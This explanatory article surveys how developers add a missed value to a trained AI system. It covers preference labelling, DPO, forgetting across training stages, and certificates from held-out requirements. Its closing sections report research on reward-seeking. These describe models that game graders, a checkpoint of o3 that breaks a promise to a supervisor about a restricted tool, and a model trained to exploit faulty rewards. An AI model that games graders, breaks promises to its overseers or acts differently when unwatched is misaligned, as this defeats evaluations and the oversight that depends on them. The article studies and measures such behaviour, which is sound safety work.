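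Bobu and her co-authors first taught a real robot arm six features themselves, such as keeping the cup upright and staying away from a person. They tested each learned feature on 10,000 states of the arm, many of them far from any trace. Most closely matched the intended features. The worst match was the most complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects.

The network performed poorly when it received both positions and orientations, because the two were correlated in the data. So the researchers gave it only one kind of input for each feature. Designers may not know which inputs an unanticipated value depends on.

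The researchers also compared their method with one that learns the whole reward from task demonstrations. With one feature missing, their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, and the other method did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. A trace only has to convey what matters, while a demonstration also has to convey how much it matters.

Twelve people then taught three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the experts'. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. The study therefore doesn't show that people can identify a value without being told what it is, or teach something as abstract as comfort. In a longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022),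 people taught the robot every feature from scratch. The method usually still beat learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

### Changing the scene instead of the robot

When a person moves a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge and any cup beside the laptop, so the robot may learn to avoid the wrong thing. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes keeping the robot's path fixed and letting the person rearrange the objects until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can infer that the laptop is what matters.

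They tested this with a cup next to the laptop. When trained on movements of the arm, no model learned that only the laptop mattered. One of their models learned roughly the right feature from edits to the scene. This model received measurements that the designers had chosen, such as the arm's distance from each object. Two other models, which had to learn such relationships themselves, marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the original 2021 method failed to link the feature to the laptop.

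In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers added traces with a closed cup to show that distance from the laptop didn't matter in that case. The two models that learned relationships on their own had almost no error with the closed cup, whereas the 2021 method couldn't distinguish between the cups.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have yet to study how other people would edit a scene. They also listed in advance the properties an object could have, such as open, fragile or hot. If a preference depended on a property not on the list, such as whether a cup belonged to a guest, the system could not learn it from any number of edits.

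### What a new objective costs in labels

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a scene edit is a pair of answers that differ only in whether they respect the missing value. To teach a chatbot to write for people who use screen readers, developers could present the same prices in a coloured table and in a paragraph that makes sense when read aloud. If the paragraph were also friendlier and more accurate, the model might learn friendliness or accuracy instead. Developers also need an equivalent of the closed cup, such as pairs in which a sighted user asks for a table and should get one.

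People then have to judge these pairs. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that the cost of labels grows in proportion to the number of objectives. If a developer has labelled 10,000 pairs on each of four objectives, labelling the same pairs on a fifth takes another 10,000 judgements.

Their method buys only the labels that are likely to change the model most. It scores each combination of a pair and an objective by:

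|q − p| × novelty

Here q is the probability the model in training assigns to the first answer being better, and p is an estimate of the probability that a labeller judging by this objective would say it is better. Novelty is how much the model would learn from the label beyond what it can learn from the labels already collected for that objective. If q is 0.8 and p is 0.3, the label will probably correct the model. If both are 0.8, the label will probably only confirm what the model has learned.

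The score doesn't work at first for a new value. With no information about the value, q and p both start at 0.5, so every pair scores zero. The method therefore begins with a round of labels on randomly chosen pairs.

The researchers collected 300 labels in each of six rounds, or 1,800 in total. Each round offered 3,000 pairs to choose from, and labeling all of them in the five-objective dataset would have taken 15,000 labels. The method achieved the highest average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. With two objectives, one model scored 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random selection. With five objectives, the same model scored 69.55, compared with 69.46 for random selection, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Careful selection may therefore save few labels when there are many objectives.

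More usefully, they found that leaving out pairs of responses on which two objectives disagree, as some earlier methods do because they treat them as noise, lowered the average reward in all nine combinations. For example, if a table is better for comparing prices and a paragraph is better for listening, the model can learn from the pair where it has to make a trade-off.

Vu and colleagues used existing reward models to label the pairs. For a value that the original training objectives omitted, developers would instead have to persuade suitable people to judge pairs in every round.

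### Training on everything or only on the new value

Once developers have labelled pairs for the new objective, they can retrain the model on all its objectives together or continue training it on the new one alone. Joint training keeps rewarding the old values, but it requires the old data and scorers, and much more computing. Training on the new pairs alone avoids these requirements, but it no longer includes a signal to keep the model from losing the old values.

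Joint training also requires a weight for each objective. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that models learn some objectives faster than others, so training with fixed weights continues to put effort into objectives that have stopped improving. This could easily happen when developers add a new value to several that the model has already learned.

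One of the study's two methods shifts weight during training towards the objectives where further learning helps most. The other keeps the weights fixed but increases the whole reward when the model reaches a better combination of scores than before. On maths problems, with accuracy given the most weight, the second method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens (pieces of words) and slightly improved clarity. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. All three objectives had automatic scorers from the start, so the study doesn't show what happens when developers add one later.

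To train on the new pairs alone, developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × h)

h = log [π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. So h measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference does. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in the model's preferences affects the loss.

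At the start, the two models are identical, so h is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by eight, h is log 8, or 2.08. With β at 0.3, the loss falls to 0.43.

Every term in this formula concerns the new pairs. If those pairs test only whether an answer works when read aloud, the loss doesn't measure whether the model becomes less honest on other prompts. The reference copy discourages large changes, but it only indirectly protects behaviour the new pairs don't cover.

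### What later training does to earlier values

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much protection earlier values need in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second. They used two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders, with up to 9,000 pairs per objective. Training changed only an adapter, a set of added parameters about 1% the size of the model.

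Each objective was measured by its margin and its accuracy. The margin is the average of β × h over test pairs, relative to the original model, so zero means no change. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model favoured the better answer more than the original did, so 50% is neutral. The table shows what happened to the objective trained first.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | First objective's margin, before and after second stage | Its accuracy, before and after |
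|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
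| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

In HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, while the reverse order removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. In UltraFeedback, training on either objective improved the other, which makes sense because both reward answers that address the question accurately. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness improved during helpfulness training. Many of its safety pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, so the model had already learned a much stronger preference for safe answers than in HH-RLHF.

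The first stage of training can also damage the value that the second stage is meant to add. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone reduced accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, well below neutral, and helpfulness training then raised it to 57.8%. A developer who tested only the value being trained at each stage would have missed the initial drop.

The results suggest that training order matters. In both datasets that pair helpfulness with harmlessness, training on harmlessness first left the model with higher final margins on both objectives. In HH-RLHF, for example, the margins were 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness, compared with 0.609 and 0.228 in the other order. Neither order had this advantage in the other two datasets, and each result comes from a single run, so the findings justify comparing orders but don't establish a general rule. A value discovered after release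 will also be trained last unless the developer goes back to an earlier version of the model.

### Losses that an average hides

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin nearly doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by 10 points. This can happen when the margins of some pairs rise a lot and others fall slightly below zero. For example, if ten pairs each start with a margin of 0.6, and six rise to 2 while four fall to −0.2, the average rises to 1.12 but accuracy drops from 100% to 60%.

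Bhandari and colleagues therefore tracked individual pairs, using a margin adjusted for answer length. Even in UltraFeedback, where both averages rose sharply, about a fifth of the pairs for the first objective didn't improve. In HH-RLHF, when harmlessness was the second objective, only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The largest losses were among the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident. Part of this may be chance, since pairs selected for high scores tend to score lower later, but in UltraFeedback the most confident quarter gained the most.

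The choice of measure can change the conclusion. After coherence training in HelpSteer2, the average margin for verbosity fell by 7%, but when the researchers controlled for length, 61% of the pairs improved.

They also looked for a cause by comparing gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would alter the loss fastest. The cosine of the angle between two objectives' gradients is −1 if they point in opposite directions, in which case each step that improves one objective harms the other. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case a small step for one objective should barely affect the other.

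In all eight runs, the average cosine between the two objectives' gradients was between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. This suggests that training on the second objective didn't weaken the first by directly opposing it. The model may instead have drifted as many small steps added up, or lost old behaviour because it no longer saw examples of it.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers measured the cosine only five to eight times per run, on a single batch of old examples. The adapter has 84 million parameters, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so even −0.007 might reflect some real opposition. More importantly, the cosine was near zero both when the first objective lost most of its margin and when its margin more than doubled. Developers therefore can't use this check to predict whether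 an update is safe, and have to measure the old behaviour directly.

### Anchoring a model to its earlier behaviour

One way to limit these losses is to add protection for old values to the loss. In their survey, Chen and colleagues express this general approach, called continual alignment, as:

loss = new preference loss + λ × R − γ × M

R penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier versions or from the preferences they learned, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. M is an optional term for stored or retrieved examples of earlier preferences, and γ sets its weight.

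*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a more specific version, which multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by (1 − σ)². The multiplier is 0.01 for a pair the model already gets right with σ at 0.9, and 0.81 for one it gets wrong with σ at 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on what the model hasn't learned or has forgotten. The method also saves a fifth of the data from each stage to mix into later training, and reduces the part of each update that overlaps with earlier updates.

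Li and colleagues trained a model on six existing datasets in turn and report that their method retained old preferences better than existing methods while learning new ones. It is less clear which part of the method caused the improvement. In the June 2026 study, the updates barely overlapped with earlier ones, yet some old preferences still weakened. But in Chen and colleagues' comparison on text tasks, a method that keeps whole groups of updates at right angles to one another had an average forgetting rate of 9, compared with 40 for plain sequential training.

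Replaying old examples has a simpler rationale, since the model keeps practising what it used to do. Developers may not need to store the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny model trained on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. When the model also practised on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot nothing. But the right answers in addition never change. If a chatbot generates its own old answers about prices, many will contain the tables that blind users can't use, and replaying them would teach it the habit the developers want to correct.

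Chen and colleagues distinguish this conflict between old and new values from ordinary forgetting, and note that most current methods address only forgetting. A retention penalty, like the KL penalty, preserves bad behaviour as well as good, so somebody has to remove the replayed examples that conflict with the new value or decide which value takes priority.

### Admitting objectives in stages

Another approach keeps the old objectives in the reward and controls when a new one joins them. In *STAGE* (August 2026), Tong, Zhang and colleagues started training with one objective and eventually used 15, including accuracy, candour, creativity and ethical compliance. A short trial run set their order, from hardest to learn to easiest.

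At each step, the system compares every active objective's average score with its best score so far in that stage. It admits the next objective when all the gaps are small, both at that step and added up over a recent period. If this doesn't happen within a set number of steps (100 in the main experiment), it admits the next objective anyway. The check only measures whether scores are stable, so an objective stuck at a poor score can pass.

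The system also gives more weight to the active objectives on which an answer scores lowest. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are about 65% and 35%.

The researchers tested the method on 16 benchmarks, with another model judging the answers.

| Training method | Average, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Average, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.8 | 52.4 |
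| One objective after another | 6.6 | 23.1 |
| All objectives from the start | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 |

The low scores for training on one objective after another may be weaker evidence for keeping old objectives active than they seem. The researchers had to adapt sequential training to their data, and a drop this large looks more like a training failure than like the partial losses in the June study.

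STAGE's lead over training on all objectives from the start depends heavily on two benchmarks, both apparently from a test of needless refusals. Without them, the smaller model averages 40.3 with STAGE and 40.7 with all objectives from the start. For the larger model, the averages are 60.6 and 59.4. A version of STAGE with only the adaptive weights also did well on those two benchmarks, so much of the gain there may have little to do with when each objective was added.

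Tong and colleagues chose all 15 objectives before training and had scores for each from the trial run onwards. Li and colleagues also chose their six datasets in advance, so neither study tested an unforeseen value. A sixteenth objective discovered after release would have no place in STAGE's order and no examples chosen with it in mind, although developers could still follow STAGE in keeping the first 15 active. Tong and colleagues also didn't measure how much each objective declined after they added a new one, and each of their results comes from one run.

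### A procedure for adding a value

The steps below combine these results into a procedure for the chatbot that serves blind users badly. No study has tested the whole procedure, and the thresholds are only examples.

The developers should start by asking people who use screen readers to judge a few hundred randomly chosen pairs of responses, then pairs that differ only in how well they work when read aloud. The data should also include requests for which a table is the right format and cases where the new value conflicts with an old one. The developers should set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing, including all the prompts from some contributors, so that the model can't pass by learning one person's taste.

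Before training, developers measure the released model on every old objective, including any that seem unrelated. OpenAI's October 2025 update of GPT-5, which targeted mental health and emotional reliance, is a useful example. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and published scores for its older safety categories beside those for the new ones. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

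The developers should also keep comparing later versions with the same original model. If each of five updates costs two points of honesty, a comparison with only the previous version shows a small loss every time and never the total of ten. A common summary is the forgetting rate:

forgetting rate = average over old objectives of (best earlier score − final score)

If safety has fallen from 95 to 91, helpfulness has fallen from 80 to 78 and honesty hasn't changed, the rate is 2, the average of the three changes. Since this average doesn't show the four-point fall in safety, the developers should also report the largest fall and the share of prompts on which the model did worse.

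Developers can start by training a small adapter on the new pairs and a sample of old ones, which takes little compute. If scores on the old objectives don't fall, they may need nothing more. If scores do fall, the next step is to train on all the old objectives and the new one together, raising the new one's weight gradually. If harmlessness is among the objectives that fall, a second trial is worthwhile, starting from an earlier version of the model and training harmlessness before the others. When old and new values conflict, the developers have to choose between them before training continues, because changing the training order won't settle which value should take priority.

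Some results should then stop the release:

| Result | Why it should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Blind testers can use no more of the answers than before, even though the reward score rose | The model has learned to please the scorer |
| Sighted users who ask for a table no longer get one | The model has learned the new value too broadly |
| An old safety score falls by more than 2 points | The update has probably weakened a value that protects people |
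| The average holds, but one kind of request gets clearly worse | Gains elsewhere are hiding a loss for some users |
| The model does something seriously harmful that the old version didn't | One such case may matter more than any average |

The 2-point limit assumes 1,000 test prompts per objective. At a score of about 95%, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 2 points between two versions tested on separate samples. To detect a smaller loss, the developers need to use more prompts, or run both versions on the same prompts and read the answers that changed.

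## Testing the corrected system on requirements it was not trained on

After retraining the chatbot, its developers need to test whether blind users can now use its answers with screen readers, but they learn little from that test about the next value they have missed. Suppose people reading in a second language then complain that they can't follow the chatbot's idioms. The retraining may already have helped these readers if the model learned to consider how each person takes in an answer, but not if it only learned to avoid tables. The model could get the same score on the screen-reader test in both cases.

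Developers can learn more by keeping some requirements out of training and using them only for testing. This goes further than the usual practice of holding back some prompts, because the model gets no training on those requirements. This test would be pointless for the clinic's booking program, which can't have a feature that nobody wrote. But a trained model sometimes satisfies a requirement that nobody gave it, and the test can measure how often.

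### Requirements drawn from a population

*Alignment via Generalization*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, provides a mathematical framework for such tests. It defines each requirement by a loss, which scores how bad a response is from 0 to 1; a distribution of situations in which the requirement matters; and a threshold, τ, which is the highest acceptable average loss. For the screen-reader requirement, the loss could be 1 if a listener can't use the answer and 0 if they can. The situations would be conversations in which someone mentions a screen reader. A threshold of 0.1 would allow one unusable answer in ten.

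Testing each requirement on its own situations keeps an average score from hiding failures on rare dangers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. One model might predict drivers' exact position on wide, empty roads slightly better than another, but respond much worse to rare hazards. It could still have the higher average score, because hazards make up so little of the data. A separate requirement for hazards would expose the problem, and the threshold stops better driving on empty roads from making up for it.

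The framework treats requirements as random draws from a population of everything the developers want. If r is a model's average loss on a requirement, its overall risk is:

R = average of [max(0, r − τ)]²

The gap between trained and unseen requirements is then:

G = R over the population − R over the training requirements

Suppose a model meets all its training requirements, so its training risk is 0. In the full population of requirements, it meets 80%, exceeds the threshold by 0.1 on another 10%, and exceeds it by 0.3 on the last 10%. Averaging the squared excesses gives a population risk of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.01, so the gap between the two risks is also 0.01. A small gap doesn't show that the model does well, because a model that does equally badly on trained and unseen requirements has no gap.

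The simplest method in the paper needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and an error of 0.1 is ten times the gap here. A cleverer method needs fewer examples than the simplest one at higher precision. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, any method needs about four times as many requirements to halve the error.

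### A certificate for unseen requirements

Developers deciding whether to release a system may only need to know that serious violations are uncommon, which takes much less testing to establish. After finishing the model, they draw n requirements at random from the population and test the model on k fresh examples for each. They accept the model only if its average loss on each requirement is within the threshold.

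The numbers depend on three choices. The margin, γ, is how far above a threshold counts as a serious violation. The tolerance, ε, is the largest acceptable share of requirements with serious violations. The last choice, δ, is the acceptable chance of passing a model that exceeds this share. The formulas, rounded up, are:

k = ln 2 / (2γ²)

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

Suppose the developers want 95% confidence that the model violates at most 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. Then k is 0.693 / 0.02 = 34.7, which rounds up to 35 examples per requirement, and n is 2 × 2.996 / 0.05 = 119.8, which rounds up to 120 requirements. The test takes 120 × 35 = 4,200 examples.

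The model might pass a requirement it seriously violates because the 35 examples happened to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−2 × 35 × 0.01), or just under 50%. So if the model seriously violates more than 5% of requirements, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that none of the 120 draws exposes one is then at most 0.975^120, or just under 5%.

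A stricter certificate costs more:

| What the developers want to certify with 95% confidence | Requirements | Examples of each | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of requirements violated by more than 0.1 | 120 | 35 | 4,200 |
| At most 5% violated by more than 0.05 | 120 | 139 | 16,680 |
| At most 1% violated by more than 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |

Writing a good requirement may be harder than collecting examples of it. Under the theorem, developers can use 70 requirements instead of 120 if they test each on 100 examples, for a total of 7,000 examples. Even with unlimited examples of each, they would still need about 60 requirements.

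The 95% means that a model with too many serious violations would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a passing model is good. If a company tested hundreds of bad models and very few good ones, many of those that passed could still be bad.

The test also rejects many acceptable models. With a threshold of 0.1 and 35 examples per requirement, a model can give at most three unusable answers on each requirement. If 1% of its answers are unusable on every requirement, it passes all 120 about 95% of the time. If 5% are unusable, which is half the limit, it has about a 10% chance of failing each requirement and will almost never pass them all. Developers who don't want to reject such a model can test more examples of each requirement.

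When a model fails, its developers will want to fix what the test exposed. The requirements that guided the repair are then no longer independent evidence, so the next certificate must be based on newly drawn requirements. Otherwise, a team could keep adjusting the model until it passed the same 120 requirements and learn little about whether it meets any others.

Existing tests of unseen principles are small by this standard. Bell and colleagues held out 16 principles, and Yu and colleagues held out 50. Even if the principles were drawn at random, the judges made no mistakes and a model followed every principle, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for similar principles would be about 17% with 16 principles and 6% with 50.

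### What the certificate can't cover

The certificate applies only to the population the requirements were drawn from, so the test misses any value outside that population. This is a serious weakness for omitted values, because the people who define the population may be the same people who missed the value. A long list of requirements can also contain many versions of one idea. For example, "avoid tables", "avoid colour" and "avoid diagrams" may add little variety, and splitting them between training and test would make the model look better at generalising than it is.

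Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it might share the tested model's blind spots. Developers could also test on requirements from complaints and incident reports that the training team hasn't seen. Training on the needs known before a certain date and testing on those that emerged later would be useful because it resembles the situation developers will face after release. This test would still be imperfect, since the spacecraft teams' late requirements mostly came from rare events and failing hardware and might not have resembled earlier ones.

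The system can violate a rare value without the test detecting it, even if that value is in the population. If a value accounts for 1% of the population, there is a 30% chance that none of the 120 draws includes it. The certificate also permits serious violations of up to 5% of requirements, and these could include the most important one. Developers should therefore test the values that prevent the worst harm every time, instead of relying on random draws to include them.

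Rare failures within a requirement are just as easy to miss. If a coding agent deletes a user's home directory once in 1,000 tasks, a 35-task test has only a 3.4% chance of detecting this.

The population can also change after the test, as it did when people started running Codex on their own computers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no fixed set of human values exists for a system to match, partly because using AI may change what people want. Großmann also cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system's behaviour across an unlimited range of situations. The certificate is compatible with that proof, because it tolerates some failures and assumes a fixed population. But if the population changes, the certificate can go out of date, even when nobody has changed the model.

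The theory doesn't yet explain how to produce a model that will pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a model is failing. If the model misses one requirement's threshold by 0.2 and meets another's with 0.1 to spare, a single update with a learning rate of 1 changes their weights from 50% each to 57% and 43%. They prove that the method can satisfy every training requirement, provided some model could meet them all with room to spare and training reliably finds a nearly optimal model for any weights. They leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it will also do well on unseen ones.

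### Teaching principles instead of cases

One way to prepare a model for cases nobody listed in advance is to teach it general principles and let it work out what they imply. OpenAI moved further in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations that instructions don't cover.

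According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. A model that had learned this principle well might realise, even without a rule about screen readers, that someone listening through one can't use an answer about green cells. It might also steer around the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's mover example, because it would know that people don't want their belongings broken.

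But a model that infers unstated wishes can infer them wrongly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that a purely literal model fails in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". The same passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

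Mowshowitz considers many of the document's new examples too easy, because several principles lead to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict, and only a case where they conflict would reveal which one the model puts first. For instance, if a blind user asks for a table to send to a sighted colleague, care for the listener might lead the model to write a paragraph, while faithfulness to the request requires a table.

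Replacing detailed guidance with broader principles can also remove values. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, including instructions to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz thinks are more than matters of style. It also lowered the priority of controlling side effects, so users can now override that principle. Mowshowitz reports that an AI model judged this change to have no practical effect, but users of coding agents have complained about side effects. Developers who shorten a specification should keep the deleted clauses as test requirements, to check whether the broader principles still cover them.

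A model may not have learned the principles its developer publishes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rewritten rulebook and is testing new training methods to teach the values.

Some evidence suggests that training on broad traits can carry over to new situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios. The models improved on several broader alignment tests. OpenAI's training data were not public, so Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic data.

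Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The model improved on the traits it was trained on, even in subject areas left out of training. It also did better on general alignment tests and was harder to corrupt by telling it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

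The held-out subject areas test whether a trained trait spreads to new topics, not whether the model acquires a trait nobody trained. The general alignment tests come closer to measuring the latter, although they may overlap with the trained traits. Both studies relied on rewards for good behaviour, so they don't show whether explaining the reasons for a principle helps. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same cases, one with the reasons and one without, and comparing them on held-out requirements.

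### Pleasing the grader

A model can do well on held-out requirements without having learned the values behind them. It may instead have learned to work out what the grader (any process that scores its output) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

A model that behaves well because it expects cheating to be caught differs from one that exploits a faulty reward, since its behaviour is what the developers wanted. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could write code to pass only the specific tests it has seen, but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the shortcut. The same model might cheat if it thought nobody would check.

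Testing on held-out requirements can't reveal whether a model is just good at guessing what graders want, because those requirements are graded too. Such a model may pass all 120 requirements in the certificate, including ones it has never encountered. But it may also copy a grader's mistakes, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable when nobody is grading.

Højmark and colleagues found signs of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without it. The researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents about what graders and OpenAI's leadership prefer. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described graders that reward finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. It broke its promise 9% of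 the time when the documents reversed these preferences. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The increase also varied between tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the increase with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Reward-seeking is therefore a possible result of reinforcement learning that developers should check for, but not an inevitable one.

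Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure for reward-seeking. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

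An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy multiplies its odds by e^0.01, and training lasts 1,000 steps. One strategy is a habit that works on only one kind of task. The other is guessing what the grader wants, which works on every kind but starts with odds 1,000 times lower. With two kinds of task, the habit is rewarded on 500 steps, and its odds grow by a factor of 148. Guessing is rewarded on all 1,000 steps, and its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, but that brings them to only 22 times the habit's starting odds. With ten kinds of task, the habit is rewarded on only 100 steps and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7, so guessing overtakes it.

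Developers may want to train on many requirements so that the model will generalise. This variety should favour both pleasing the grader and a sincere concern for what people want, because either strategy would work on every kind of task. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader and the developers disagree, and then pleasing the grader earns more. Varied training is therefore safest when the graders make few mistakes, and adding many hastily written requirements could do more harm than good.

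Held-out scores can also improve by coincidence, because training changes unmeasured values that are correlated with the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this effect in a small simulated system. If short answers score well in training, the score on a held-out test on listeners may improve even though the model has learned nothing about them. That improvement could disappear on questions that need long answers.

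### Telling the two apart

Developers could test for reward-seeking by changing what the model believes about its graders and checking whether its behaviour on a held-out requirement changes. They can't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore continued training the model on material written like news articles, textbooks and research papers, so that it would absorb the beliefs as ordinary facts.

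Changing only one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be trying to please them, but it may also have concluded that users like the style. The researchers therefore trained two copies with opposite beliefs and always set the grader against someone else. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as:

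grader gap = rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

By this measure, the late version of o3 had a gap of 78 percentage points (87 − 9) on breaking its promise, compared with 16 for the earlier version.

Suppose developers have kept the requirement "preserve the user's edits" out of a coding agent's training, and the agent passes the test for it. They could train one copy to believe that graders reward preserving edits while the developers put speed first, and another copy to believe that graders reward speed while the developers put preserving edits first. The table gives invented results for three kinds of agent.

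| What drives the agent's behaviour | Spares edits when only graders want this | Spares edits when only developers want this | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader | 98% | 40% | +58 points |
| Following the developers | 45% | 97% | −52 points |
| A learned habit of protecting people's work | 95% | 94% | +1 point |

All three could have passed the original test with the same score. Only the first result would suggest that the agent passed by pleasing the grader. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change the agent's beliefs. The developers should check that both copies learned what the documents said before drawing a conclusion.

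They should also repeat the comparison with pairs that don't include a grader, such as users and developers. For o3, these gaps changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the model became more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its gap on one style of coding was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

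The invented documents can have side effects. Both sets made the early version of o3 break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the original model. The test also requires extra training for each pair of beliefs, so developers might reserve it for a sample of held-out requirements and any that protect people from serious harm.

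If the gap is large, adding more graded examples may not help. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model what graders currently reward. The developers should treat certification as evidence about situations where the model expects to be graded, and keep limiting the model's access in all others.
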